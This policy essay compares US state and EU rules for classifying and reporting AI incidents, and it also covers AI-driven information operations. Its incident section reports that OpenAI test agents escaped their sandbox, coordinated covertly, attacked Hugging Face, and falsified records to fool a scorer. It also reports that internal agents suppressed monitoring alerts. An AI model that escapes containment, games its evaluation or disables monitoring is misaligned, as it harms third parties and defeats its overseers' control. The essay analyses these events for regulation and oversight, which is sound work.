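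The comparison with nuclear material and germs has limits, because a model's abilities can change when someone gives it new tools or further training. Its hazard level might be out of date within weeks, whereas officials can weigh plutonium, and Ebola is about as dangerous in one laboratory as in another. Embedded examiners would help by seeing such changes as they happened. But they would need to be as skilled as the engineers they supervise, and companies can usually pay such people much more than regulators can.

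### Disclosure or limits

These proposals reflect a disagreement about whether governments know enough to set limits. In *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) describe a dilemma in which early rules may lock in bad policy because AI changes so fast, but waiting for better evidence may leave people unprotected. In their view, SB 53 eases the dilemma by making companies produce the evidence. Companies, which have most of the expertise, design their own safeguards and disclose what they find, and public bodies check their claims.

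ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* argues that the law provides for too little verification. Without regular checks, the state has to rely on journalists, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. SB 53 also doesn't require a company's safeguards to be adequate, so a developer could in effect write that "we do essentially nothing to assess or mitigate these risks". ARI also objects that a federal version would be hard to update and that the law provides no emergency response. Even a company that finds a substantial catastrophic risk in a model already in use has no statutory duty to reduce it.

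ARI is right about the missing duty, though a company that promises safeguards in its framework must apply them. ARI's objection about updating is weaker for a state than for Congress, as ARI acknowledges, because California's legislature can amend its laws fairly easily. Its praise for New York's ban on unreasonably risky releases is out of date, because the amended RAISE Act follows California's approach instead.

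Singer and colleagues call SB 53 a critical first step and don't claim that disclosure is enough. They want California to strengthen its system for evaluating models, get better information about serious incidents and respond to recursive self-improvement. Some of them have a stake in the approach. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar co-led the earlier state report that first outlined it and has since joined Anthropic, and an adviser to the Carnegie project now works at OpenAI. Singer and colleagues disclose both moves. These ties are a reason to look for support from people who didn't help design the policy, though they don't make the argument wrong.

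California's government has already moved closer to ARI's position. It has enacted SB 813, which creates a framework for independent organisations that assess AI, and AB 1405, which sets up a register of AI auditors. The state's Government Operations Agency went much further in November, recommending that the state set baseline safety standards and require independent testing during training, development and deployment, according to *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), an announcement from the Governor of California. The agency also recommended that the state be able to order an emergency shutdown and cap recursive self-improvement. The recommendations are not law, but Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has said he will work with the legislature on them from January, Hashim and colleagues report.

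An emergency power is easier to defend against the Carnegie dilemma than a detailed safety standard. A standard has to specify in advance which safeguards will work, and it may be wrong. A shutdown order responds to evidence about a particular model, and officials can lift it if they made a mistake. However, an order can't undo a theft of the model's weights. A shutdown may also do harm if hospitals and banks depend on the model, so the state would need to know who uses it before it could safely turn it off.

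The argument for waiting also depends on how much time is left. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher whom Hashim and colleagues quote, puts the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three. Illinois's audits don't begin until 2028. Even someone who considers Christiano's estimate far too high might want some power to intervene before then. If the estimate is roughly right, legislation that waits for several years of evidence would probably come too late.

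The evidence is also stronger for some risks than for others. Governments could set provisional limits now for network attacks and help with weapons, which companies already test for, and revise them as the tests improve. For manipulation and gradual social harms, which are much harder to test for, disclosure is a more reasonable first step. Yet the state laws require risk disclosures only for catastrophic risks, which developers already know best how to test for. A legislature that wanted evidence about other large harms could require each developer to publish a short statement of which ones it had considered and why it had set them aside.

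## How incidents are classified and reported

AI laws also classify events that have already happened, because developers may have to report them. A risk is catastrophic or systemic because of the harm it could cause, but an incident that does little harm may still provide a lot of information about future harm.

Suppose a developer believes there is a one in 100 chance each year that its agents will break out of a test, and that one breakout in 50 would cause a disaster that kills 70 people. The expected toll is 0.014 deaths a year. Then the agents break out five times in a year and harm nobody. If they continue at that rate, the expected toll is seven deaths a year, 500 times the earlier estimate. The five harmless breakouts are only weak evidence that breakouts are less dangerous than the developer believed, because if one in 50 is disastrous, there is still a 90 per cent chance that five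 in a row will do no harm.

An incident can also cause serious harm without giving engineers any new information, as when a warehouse robot with a well-known fault kills a worker. A reporting rule would have to cover both harm and warnings to capture this death as well as the five breakouts.

### Critical safety incidents in the US states

California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to report any "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The text that AGORA reproduces lists four kinds:

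- Compromised weights: someone accesses, changes or copies a frontier model's weights without permission, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- Catastrophic harm: harm results from "the materialization of a catastrophic risk".
- Loss of control: a developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- Deception: a frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. This doesn't count during an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour.

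Compromised model weights or loss of control counts as an incident if one person is injured, even if the injury is not serious. Catastrophic harm presumably counts only if it exceeds the law's thresholds for a catastrophic risk, although a lawyer could argue that the wording also covers a smaller harm when a foreseeable disaster begins to unfold. Deception is the only category that requires no harm.

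Under these rules, a developer would have to report each of the ten invented industrial accidents. It probably wouldn't have to report the January blackout, which killed far more people than any one of those accidents, because people directed the attack that caused it, the developer kept control of its model, and the model deceived nobody. A developer also wouldn't have to report that thieves had copied its most dangerous model unless someone was hurt as a result.

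In California, a developer has 15 days to report an incident after discovering it. New York and Illinois allow 72 hours under laws that take effect on 1 January 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the limit is 24 hours. In California, the developer sends that urgent notice to an authority appropriate to the danger, such as the police.

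The report can be short. California asks for the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a plain description and whether the company was using the model internally. Members of the public can also submit reports, but the Office only has to review those from developers, which are exempt from the state's public records law.

### Serious incidents in the EU

The AI Act uses the term "serious incident", which Article 3(49) defines as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of these harms:

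- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health
- "serious and irreversible" disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

One death can therefore be enough, whereas the US state laws require more than 50 deaths or serious injuries for a catastrophic risk. Disruption of critical infrastructure can qualify even if nobody is hurt, but it must be irreversible, which rules out many outages. In the hypothetical blackout, engineers restored power after five days, so it might qualify only because of the deaths and damage. An outage like CrowdStrike's, which technicians mostly repaired within a week, might not count as irreversible either.

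Providers of models with systemic risk must report serious incidents without undue delay. Commitment 9 of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* sets reporting deadlines for companies that have signed that part of the Code of Practice. It also adds serious cybersecurity breaches, which Article 3(49) does not mention, to the incidents they must report.

| Rules | Event | Deadline for the first report |
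|---|---|---|
| California | Critical safety incident | 15 days |
| New York and Illinois, from 2027 | Critical safety incident | 72 hours |
| US state laws | Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours |
| EU Code | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| EU Code | Serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and theft of model weights | 5 days |
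| EU Code | Death | 10 days |
| EU Code | Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days |

The Code's deadlines seem to depend more on whether the harm could spread than on how bad it already is. A power failure must be reported sooner than a death. A failing grid can do more damage while officials wait for the report, and reporting a death faster can't reverse it.

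The reporting period starts when the provider learns that its model was involved, and a reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough to start it. The provider must update its report at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and send a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

Signatories also agree to keep relevant records before an incident occurs because, according to the chapter's recitals, the information may be scattered or overwritten by the time a company becomes aware of one. The recitals also state that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, which should make companies a little less reluctant to send one.

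### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack and had switched off the filters that normally stop them, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. The agents were supposed to stay inside an isolated environment.

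The most detailed outside account is by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, published by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. They found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, communicated on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined the attack, which began on 11 July. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion before OpenAI had connected the intrusion to its own test.

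The known damage was small. Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed five customer datasets but had not affected other customer-facing models, datasets or applications, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). OpenAI reported no effect on customer data or its products. No injuries were reported.

The accounts differ on why the agents attacked. OpenAI said in July that the agents expected Hugging Face to hold the answers to their test. Wijk and colleagues concluded in August that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked so they could fool it.

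Wijk and colleagues had unusually good access, including about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning. But they spent only six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on what they call "often-unreliable" AI agents to analyse the material. OpenAI could redact non-public information, though the investigators wrote that it had removed nothing important to their conclusions except where noted. According to Redwood Research, the AI safety group where Greenblatt works, the investigation did not cover the agents' compromise of OpenAI's own systems, which continued after 13 July.

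### Was it a reportable incident?

The table applies both sets of rules to the intrusion.

| Category | Does the intrusion qualify? |
|---|---|
| Compromised weights (California) | No, without an injury |
| Catastrophic harm (California) | No, unless a much smaller harm can count |
| Loss of control (California) | No, because nobody is known to have been hurt |
| Deception (California) | Disputed |
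| Death or serious harm to health (EU) | No known case |
| Irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure (EU) | Very unlikely |
| Breach of fundamental-rights law (EU) | Possibly, if the datasets held personal data |
| Serious harm to property or the environment (EU) | Doubtful |
| Serious cybersecurity breach (EU Code) | Very likely |

In California, then, everything depends on deception, which has several elements.

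The agents clearly tried to deceive someone. Wijk and colleagues found that they extensively researched how to falsify or delete the records of their own work. About 7 per cent of the records the investigators evaluated contained successful falsifications, all on a small scale. However, the agents were trying to fool the scorer of a test, and it is debatable whether a scorer is part of a developer's "controls or monitoring". The agents also believed the scorer would check how they had reached their answers, which it apparently did not. That mistake may not matter, because the definition refers to the purpose of the deception and doesn't clearly require it to succeed. A developer also needs accurate records to monitor its agents, whatever the agents' reason for changing them.

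The exception for evaluations is the most contested element. It seems narrower than KQED suggests in saying that the law "expressly excludes" the kind of test OpenAI was running. The exception appears only in the deception category, and it covers an evaluation designed to elicit "this behavior", which means deceiving the developer to subvert its controls. OpenAI designed its test to elicit hacking against assigned targets. The agents had instructions to hack, but none to falsify their records or leave the test environment.

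Finally, the deception must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". Hundreds of agents escaped their developer's control and attacked another company without human direction, and California's list includes both kinds of conduct. But accessing five datasets falls far short of causing 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The law doesn't specify a baseline for measuring the increase. The risk had surely increased relative to what OpenAI believed in June, but it may not have changed relative to what the same models could already do then.

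Reasonable lawyers could therefore disagree about whether California required a report. KQED and Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, both concluded that it did not. Pho reported that Scott Wiener, the law's author, considered this a mistake. In July, Wiener had told KQED that he still thought the law was strong, though his work on it wasn't finished.

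A later event may fit the deception category better. In early October, OpenAI reported that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). If that happened during ordinary work, the exception for evaluations would not apply. The event would still fit the category only if the agents had used deception and shown an increased catastrophic risk.

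The EU result is clearer because the Code names cyberattacks and OpenAI has signed it. The Code could still apply even though most of the activity came from an unreleased research model, which was not on the EU market. Signatories accept that they should manage systemic risks throughout a model's life, including before release, and GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. Redwood Research estimates that Sol accounted for roughly 5 per cent of the activity. If the Code applied, OpenAI had five days from learning of its models' involvement to send the AI Office a first report. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities, but it is unclear whether these included the AI Office.

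### California's lawsuit

On 16 November 2026, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco. The title page of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and public nuisance law, which concerns interference with rights that a community shares. Both are older than SB 53, which the title page does not cite.

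Neither law requires the state to prove a catastrophic risk or count casualties. Bonta can also challenge a much wider range of safety claims under the Unfair Competition Law than under SB 53's ban on misleading statements.

Bonta alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment, missed or ignored earlier signs that agents had escaped, and misled the public about its safeguards. He calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". He also alleges that OpenAI's agents carried out similar attacks on other targets, including foreign government databases that held health information. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua reports that OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of these cases. No court has yet ruled on these claims.

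OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, responded that the suit appears to single out OpenAI over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He pointed to the technical and independent reports the company had published, its stronger safeguards and a new framework for identifying when agents depart from their instructions. He promised to keep working with the Attorney General on industry-wide safety standards. The existence of the same problem at other labs is relevant to whether California should regulate all of them, but it doesn't answer the claim that OpenAI misled people about its own tests.

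The state is asking for a penalty of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If the court counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation by each of the two defendants, the total would be $400,000, a trivial amount for OpenAI. The total could be much larger if the court counted a violation for each person who saw a misleading statement. The other remedies probably matter more. Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices, return improperly obtained money and give up any profits from the alleged violations.

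### Near misses

A near miss is an event that could easily have caused serious harm but did not. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) called the Hugging Face attack a "warning shot". One of the investigators used the same phrase in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, and added that it "might be the last one we get". Yet California's definition excludes most near misses because three of its four categories require actual harm.

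Aviation regulators have long treated near misses as useful evidence, because a near miss may reveal the same fault in a procedure as a collision. In the United States, pilots can report near misses confidentially to a programme run by NASA, and those who promptly report an unintentional violation are usually protected from a penalty.

California could follow this example by requiring a report whenever a model leaves the environment its developer confined it to, or enters someone else's systems without permission. Such a rule would have covered the Hugging Face intrusion as soon as OpenAI knew about it, without anyone having to decide whether it involved deception or catastrophic risk. It would probably also cover many of the 80 losses of control. Officials might receive hundreds of reports from across the industry, many of them trivial, but they can read that many if the reports are short.

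Mandatory reporting can penalize the developers that monitor most carefully, because they will find more containment failures and may look less safe as a result. In July, KQED noted that only OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly disclosed such failures, but other developers may have had them too. Wijk and colleagues wrote that concern that their own report might discourage companies from inviting outside investigators influenced some of their decisions about drafting and redactions. Confidential reporting reduces the problem, but leaves the public dependent on what officials do with the information.

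Political support for a wider rule has grown since the attack. In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had originally opposed (Constantin, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, 2026). In September, Governor Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new safety plans, reviving parts of the bill he vetoed in 2024 (CalMatters, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026).

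### Harm spread over many small events

Incident reports work even less well for accumulative harm, because each report concerns an event that someone noticed and could attribute to a model. In the invented example of the companion chatbots, the new model raised users' rate of serious depression by only a tenth. Serious harm to one person's health can be a serious incident in the EU, but for any particular user who became ill, the chance that the new model made the difference is only about one in 11. The provider could examine every case honestly, find no reasonable likelihood that its new model was responsible, and report none of the 20,000 additional cases.

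The Code lets a provider combine similar serious incidents in one report, but each incident must be serious on its own. If fraudsters use a model to take €40 from each of ten million people, the losses total €400 million, but each loss may be too small to count as serious harm to property.

Drug regulators face a similar problem with side effects. They collect reports of suspected reactions, even when doctors can't tell whether the drug was responsible, and look for unusual patterns across the reports. An AI regulator could ask providers for regular counts of their users and of certain complaints, such as those involving users in crisis or suspected fraud. A rise in the rate of complaints after a new model's release would give officials a reason to investigate, though it would not prove that the model was responsible.

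### Sorting the reports

More reports would help only if officials could find the important ones. In their Carnegie report, Singer and colleagues write that early choices, including how to triage incident information, will shape how California manages AI risks for years. They expect incidents to become more frequent and more consequential.

One simple method would be to grade each report twice, once for the harm done and once for what the event revealed about future harm. The Hugging Face intrusion would get a low grade for harm and a high one for warning. The warehouse robot would get the reverse, and officials could send that case to a workplace-safety agency. A combined grade would put both events in the middle, where a busy official might overlook them. Officials would also need to compare low-grade reports, since 80 minor escapes at one company may matter more than one larger escape.

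California has not yet had to publish official figures, but from 1 January 2027 its Office of Emergency Services must produce an annual report with anonymized, aggregated information about the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. In the EU, signatories send their incident reports to the AI Office, not to the public. The closest thing to an official count so far is more than 80 losses of control, a figure that became public only because the Attorney General investigated and then sued. California's annual report may not include those cases, because a loss of control that injures nobody is a critical safety incident only if it meets the test for deception.

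## Information operations as both a catastrophic and a systemic risk

An information operation is a coordinated and usually concealed effort to change what a population believes or does. A company that has signed the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice must always treat large-scale manipulation of this kind as a systemic risk of its model. The same risk almost never counts as catastrophic under the US state laws, even if the operation could change the result of a national election, because a change of opinion doesn't in itself kill anyone or damage property.

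Information operations are older than AI. Around the 2016 US election, the Internet Research Agency, a Russian company with hundreds of employees, ran social media accounts that posed as Americans. AI's contribution to such operations affects both how dangerous they are and whether they count as a systemic risk under the AI Act, whose definition covers only risks specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models.

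### The stages of an operation

Suppose a foreign government wants a candidate to lose an election in a country with 40 million voters, and hires an operator to run fake accounts there. The work has five stages, and only some of them need a highly capable model.

| Stage | What the operator has to do | Need for a highly capable model |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Write posts and comments and make images | Low, because models from 2023 already write convincing posts |
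| Fake accounts | Register accounts and keep platforms from closing them | Low, because phone numbers and internet addresses are the scarce items |
| Targeting | Choose whom to reach and with what message | Low, because advertising tools and public data do most of it |
| Coordination | Make hundreds of accounts behave like separate people for months | High, if the operator wants to do without staff |
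| Adaptation | See which messages work and change the plan | High, if no person is making the decisions |

Most of the operations that AI companies have described used models mainly to produce content. One operation in OpenAI's June 2025 threat report, probably run from China, used ChatGPT to write both a post and the replies to it, so that a few people's work looked like a public discussion. Ben Nimmo, who investigates such operations for OpenAI, said at the time that AI had not generally brought them more engagement.

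Anthropic had described a more advanced case that April. A commercial operator with several clients used Claude to run more than 100 political personas on X and Facebook. Claude wrote comments and coordinated the personas by deciding whether each should like, share, answer or ignore a particular post. The personas interacted with tens of thousands of real accounts. None of their posts went viral, but the operator seems to have wanted long relationships more than large audiences.

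These reports cover only operations that a company caught on its own service, and careful operators may have gone unnoticed or used other models. OpenAI described an apparent example in February 2026. A user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to plan a campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, and the model refused. The user later asked for help editing a report that suggested the campaign had gone ahead without ChatGPT.

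Schroeder and colleagues (2026) are more concerned about coordination and adaptation. Their policy article in *Science*, *How Malicious AI Swarms Can Threaten Democracy*, describes groups of AI agents that keep their own identities and memories, vary their wording while pursuing a shared goal, and adjust to people's reactions with little human supervision. Platforms often find fake accounts by looking for identical text or simultaneous posts, which a swarm could avoid.

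A swarm could also change how popular an opinion looks without persuading anyone. Suppose residents of a town post 1,000 comments about a planned refugee centre, 600 in favour and 400 against. If 100 agents add five hostile comments each, 900 of the 1,500 comments oppose the centre. The share of comments against it rises from 40 to 60 per cent, and councillors or shy supporters may act on the false impression that most residents oppose it.

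The article warns about what swarms could do but doesn't measure their effect on a real public. The technical part of the warning looks stronger now that hundreds of OpenAI agents have coordinated the Hugging Face intrusion without being told to. But to run a swarm of fake citizens, an operator would also have to keep the accounts open and get real people to pay attention.

### What persuasion experiments have measured

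*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), the largest study of AI persuasion, suggests that a model's size is not what makes it persuasive. The researchers ran three experiments with 76,977 participants, covering 707 political issues and 19 language models, some of which they had trained specifically to persuade. They also checked the accuracy of 466,769 claims the models made.

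Additional training after the main training run made models up to 51 per cent more persuasive, and better prompts made them up to 27 per cent more so. Both increased persuasiveness more than making a model larger or tailoring its arguments to the individual did. If an ordinary conversation moved people 10 points on a 100-point scale of agreement, a 51 per cent gain would raise that to about 15 points, and a 27 per cent gain to nearly 13.

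Hackenburg and colleagues found that these methods worked by making more use of a model's ability to retrieve information quickly and deploy it strategically. Where the methods made models more persuasive, they also made their claims less accurate. So the most persuasive version of a model may give the most reasons but also the least accurate ones.

The EU's definition covers risks specific to the most advanced models, and manipulation is hard to fit within it if persuasive power comes mainly from training and prompts that anyone can add to a fairly ordinary model. A provider might well have dropped manipulation from its list for that reason if the Code had not made it mandatory. The later stages of an operation fit the definition better, because running hundreds of personas for months without staff takes a capable agent. The experiments tested conversations rather than campaigns, and the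 best models of 2026 are much stronger agents than the ones in the study.

The results also affect how a provider should test. Under the Code published by the European Commission, evaluators must at least match the methods that likely attackers could use to bring out a model's abilities. A provider that tested only its public chatbot could therefore badly underestimate the risk. By the figures above, it would record 10 points when an operator who could retrain the model might achieve 15.

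Attitudes are only part of what matters, since people may agree with a chatbot and then do nothing about it. In a study published in March, Google DeepMind (2026) measures both how well a model manipulates people (efficacy) and how readily it tries to (propensity). Researchers record participants' views and then randomly assign them to one of three groups. One gets material without AI, another talks to a model explicitly instructed to steer people, and the third talks to a model without such instructions. The researchers then record participants' views again and also test their behaviour, which improves on a questionnaire alone.

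### From one conversation to a population

A model that changes people's minds in an experiment may have almost no effect on a whole country. Participants in a study have agreed to read what the model writes. Someone running an information operation has to find people who will listen, and those people also hear from their families, newspapers and the other candidates.

Suppose the operator in the election example runs 5,000 fake accounts whose posts reach 2 million voters. One in 100 of these voters talks with an agent, which makes 20,000 conversations. One conversation in 20 changes a vote, but half of those voters change back by election day. The operation therefore changes 500 of the 40 million votes. Making the agents 51 per cent more persuasive would raise that to 755, while reaching ten times as many people would raise it to 5,000.

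A popular chatbot already reaches a large audience, which is the hardest thing to achieve with fake accounts. A chatbot with 10 million users in the same country might be asked about the election by one in ten of them. If its provider gave it a subtle slant that changed only one vote in every 100 of those conversations, and half of those voters changed back, the slant would still move 5,000 votes. That is ten times as many as the operator moved, even though the operator's agents were five times as persuasive.

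Simon and Altay (2025) make the sceptical case in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They argue that false content was already plentiful before generative AI, and that demand limits how much of it people read. Better-made fakes add little, because crude ones work on people who already want to believe them. Mass persuasion is difficult, and personalised messages still have to reach the right person at the right moment. They also point out that the 2024 elections passed without the widespread, effective AI deception that many commentators had predicted.

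Simon and Altay's argument about demand fits the documented operations well, since most reached small audiences. Their evidence from 2024 is a weaker guide to the future, because hardly anyone could run a swarm of capable agents then. It also concerns elections, where each person persuaded changes one vote. In some other settings, a small number of people can set off a much larger reaction.

AI agents could cause a bank run by spreading a false rumour. Suppose they persuade 2 per cent of a bank's customers that it is about to fail, and those customers withdraw their money. Once the other customers notice the withdrawals, they have reason to withdraw too, even if they don't believe the rumour, because whoever comes last may lose money. In March 2023, customers of Silicon Valley Bank tried to withdraw $42 billion in a single day, after real losses at the bank became public and worried investors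 and company founders told one another to leave. No AI was involved, but officials would have little time to correct a false rumour if a run moved that fast.

Riots can grow in a similar way, since people who would never start a riot may join one. The average effect of AI on opinion is therefore a poor guide to the worst outcomes. An operation that barely changed national polls could still do great harm if it reached customers of a fragile bank or residents of a tense town.

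### How each set of rules classifies an operation

The European Commission's text of the Code defines harmful manipulation as the risk that a model helps someone carry out a "strategic distortion" of what large populations or important decision-makers believe or do, through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting. Because the definition includes decision-makers, targeting a single central banker could count. Long exchanges and influence that people can't reasonably detect are particular concerns.

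This definition does not require deaths, losses or a single incident, so it could cover a campaign that does accumulative harm by lowering trust in elections a little each year.

The Digital Services Act (DSA) also uses the term "systemic risk" but applies it to services rather than models. Under Article 34, very large platforms and search engines must assess their systemic risks every year and before introducing features likely to have a critical effect on them. They must cover actual or foreseeable negative effects on civic discourse, elections and public security, and consider how fake accounts or automated manipulation of the service might contribute. Article 35 requires them to reduce the risks they find with reasonable, proportionate and effective measures, such as changing how they recommend posts.

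The DSA applies whether an information operation uses the newest AI model, an older one or human workers. In December 2024, the Commission opened proceedings against TikTok over its handling of election risks, without having to show that a frontier model had been involved. The proceedings began shortly after Romania's constitutional court annulled the first round of a presidential election amid concerns about manipulation.

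Under the US state laws, by contrast, an information operation is a catastrophic risk only if it could cause enough casualties or losses in a single incident to meet the law's threshold, and only if the model does one of the things the law lists. Those lists don't include persuasion, lies or election interference.

### One campaign that counts everywhere

The election campaign meets no part of the state definition. Suppose the operator's agents also invent a kidnapping, blame it on a minority, and set off a night of riots that kills sixty people. The deaths exceed the casualty threshold and arise from one incident, but because people planned the campaign and supervised the agents, the campaign is still not a catastrophic risk under that definition.

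If the agents had acted without meaningful supervision, the question would be whether their conduct would have been murder or assault if a person had done it. In California, someone who encourages a killing can be guilty of murder even if they were far away. Agents that told a crowd to kill particular people might therefore qualify, but probably not if they only spread a false story that made people angry enough to attack.

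A bank run can fit more clearly if it begins with a crime named in the law. Suppose a criminal starts a group of agents, tells them to make money and never looks at them again. The agents threaten to ruin a bank unless it pays. The bank pays $5 million, but the agents demand more. When the bank refuses, they use thousands of fake customers to spread the rumour that it is insolvent. The bank fails within a weekend, and depositors lose 15 per cent of the $8 billion they held above the insurance limit, or $1.2 billion.

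The agents took money through threats without anyone supervising them, and this is extortion, which is on the state list. They carried out their threat by causing the bank run, so a court would probably treat the extortion and the run as one incident. The loss is over $1 billion even without the shareholders' lost equity value, which doesn't count. If a developer could foresee this and the risk was material, it would be a catastrophic risk.

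| Invented campaign | US state laws | EU Code of Practice | Digital Services Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| People direct fake accounts that change an election result | Not catastrophic | Systemic | Systemic, on a very large platform |
| People direct a campaign that sets off a riot and kills 60 | Not catastrophic, because people direct it | Systemic | Systemic, on a very large platform |
| Unsupervised agents extort a bank and cause a run that costs depositors $1.2 billion | Catastrophic | Systemic | Systemic, on a very large platform |

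The result for the bank depends partly on how the government responds. After Silicon Valley Bank failed, American officials used a legal power called the "systemic risk exception" to guarantee all its deposits, and depositors lost nothing. A rescue like that would move the loss to the deposit insurance fund. A lawyer could argue that the fund's money is property too, but it would be odd if the classification of an AI risk depended on who paid for the rescue.

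The examples also show that the manipulation itself matters little in the state laws. The agents lied to thousands of customers to start the run, but the case met the definition because of a demand for money from one bank.

### Why OpenAI and Google DeepMind disagree

In 2025 two leading developers changed their policies on this risk in opposite directions. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework had tracked persuasion as one of four categories, along with cybersecurity, CBRN threats and model autonomy, until the company removed it in April. OpenAI's announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), explains that the company would deal with persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, limits on using its tools for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

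OpenAI's stated reasons in the framework were that many of the problems "require solutions at a systemic or societal level" and that persuasion does not fit the framework's criteria for severe harm. The company also mentioned its work on a technical standard for recording where digital content comes from, and its support for state laws on the subject. Such records can help people check a photograph, but they do little about persuasive text comments from a friendly stranger.

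The company did not say which of its five criteria persuasion fails. It probably fails on severity, because few influence campaigns could do harm on the scale the framework covers. It might also fail the "net new" criterion, since governments ran large influence operations with paid staff before 2021. And it might fail the requirement that harm be immediate or impossible to remedy, because people can change their minds and a court can annul an election, although a war or a bank run started by a false story would be much harder to undo.

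Outsiders were divided over the removal, and some critics objected to it. Shyam Krishna of the research organisation RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI appeared to be "shifting its approach" and might now treat persuasion as a wider matter for society and regulators. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, criticised a different change, the company's decision to stop requiring safety tests for fine-tuned models. His objection also applies to persuasion, because additional training made models considerably more persuasive in experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues.

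In September, Google DeepMind (2025) added a Critical Capability Level for harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework. Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) reports that the company was concerned about models that people could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in high-stakes situations. A representative told Axios that the company had developed new tests for this ability, including some with human participants.

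The current version, from April 2026, keeps the level but labels it exploratory and warns that it may change substantially. Google DeepMind accepts that manipulation tends to cause harm more slowly than other dangerous capabilities and that society has defences against it, and concludes that expensive protection against model theft isn't justified. OpenAI treats the speed of harm as one of the tests for whether to track a capability, while Google DeepMind tracks manipulation anyway and uses the slower pace of harm to decide how strongly to protect the model.

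Google DeepMind's approach seems better on this point, because a company can learn from tests even if it doesn't yet know how much protection the results warrant. But the level commits the company to less than it appears to, because a model reaches it only if it can change beliefs and behaviour enough to add expected harm "at severe scale", and Google DeepMind gives no figure for that scale. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the update, finds that the framework as a whole still relies on internal judgement with little outside accountability.

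OpenAI may yet change its position. In August 2026 it announced that it was rewriting the framework after the Hugging Face intrusion and early evidence about its Astra model (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). However, OpenAI's own statement discusses monitoring, alignment and security, and doesn't mention persuasion.

OpenAI has also had to address the subject again for legal purposes. Its Frontier Governance Framework, the public summary of its compliance with the Code, lists harmful manipulation as a specified risk and gives influence operations and election interference as examples. In it, OpenAI estimates the severity and probability of the other three specified risks but says it is "still in the early stages" of developing an approach to this one. It believes monitoring after release will often work better than testing beforehand.

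OpenAI's public document describes three capability tiers each for cyber offence, CBRN and loss of control, but none for manipulation. This may not be enough under the Code, which requires measurable capability tiers for every specified risk. The full version that goes to the AI Office may contain more.

OpenAI's preference for monitoring has some merit. An operation's success depends heavily on accounts and audiences, which no test of a model can measure, and OpenAI found the operations in its threat reports by watching how people used its service. But monitoring can't help once an operator switches to another company's model, as the user who wanted to discredit Takaichi apparently did, or runs an open-weight model on a private computer. In those cases, a provider's only warning is likely to come from tests before release.

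The AI Office has taken up the question with the companies that signed the Code, whose taskforce discussed scenarios of harmful manipulation in March 2026. According to CADE, the Office also raised data on real-world use at the July meeting. Such data would usefully supplement tests before release. A provider could test how persuasive its model is, then check its usage data for signs of an operation, such as one customer writing in the voices of 200 different people.

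### Who is responsible, the model or the platform?

In the election example, the model's provider has to consider how its model might help the operator, and a very large platform has to consider how the operator might exploit its service. Under recital 118 of the AI Act, a company that builds a model into its own very large platform is presumed to meet the corresponding AI Act duties if it complies with the DSA, unless the model creates significant systemic risks that the DSA doesn't cover.

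The AI Act also bans AI systems that use deliberately manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways that cause significant harm. It classifies systems intended to influence votes as high-risk, except for tools that only help with a campaign's internal organisation. These rules are useful against a company that sells such a system openly, but an anonymous operator abroad is unlikely to comply with them.

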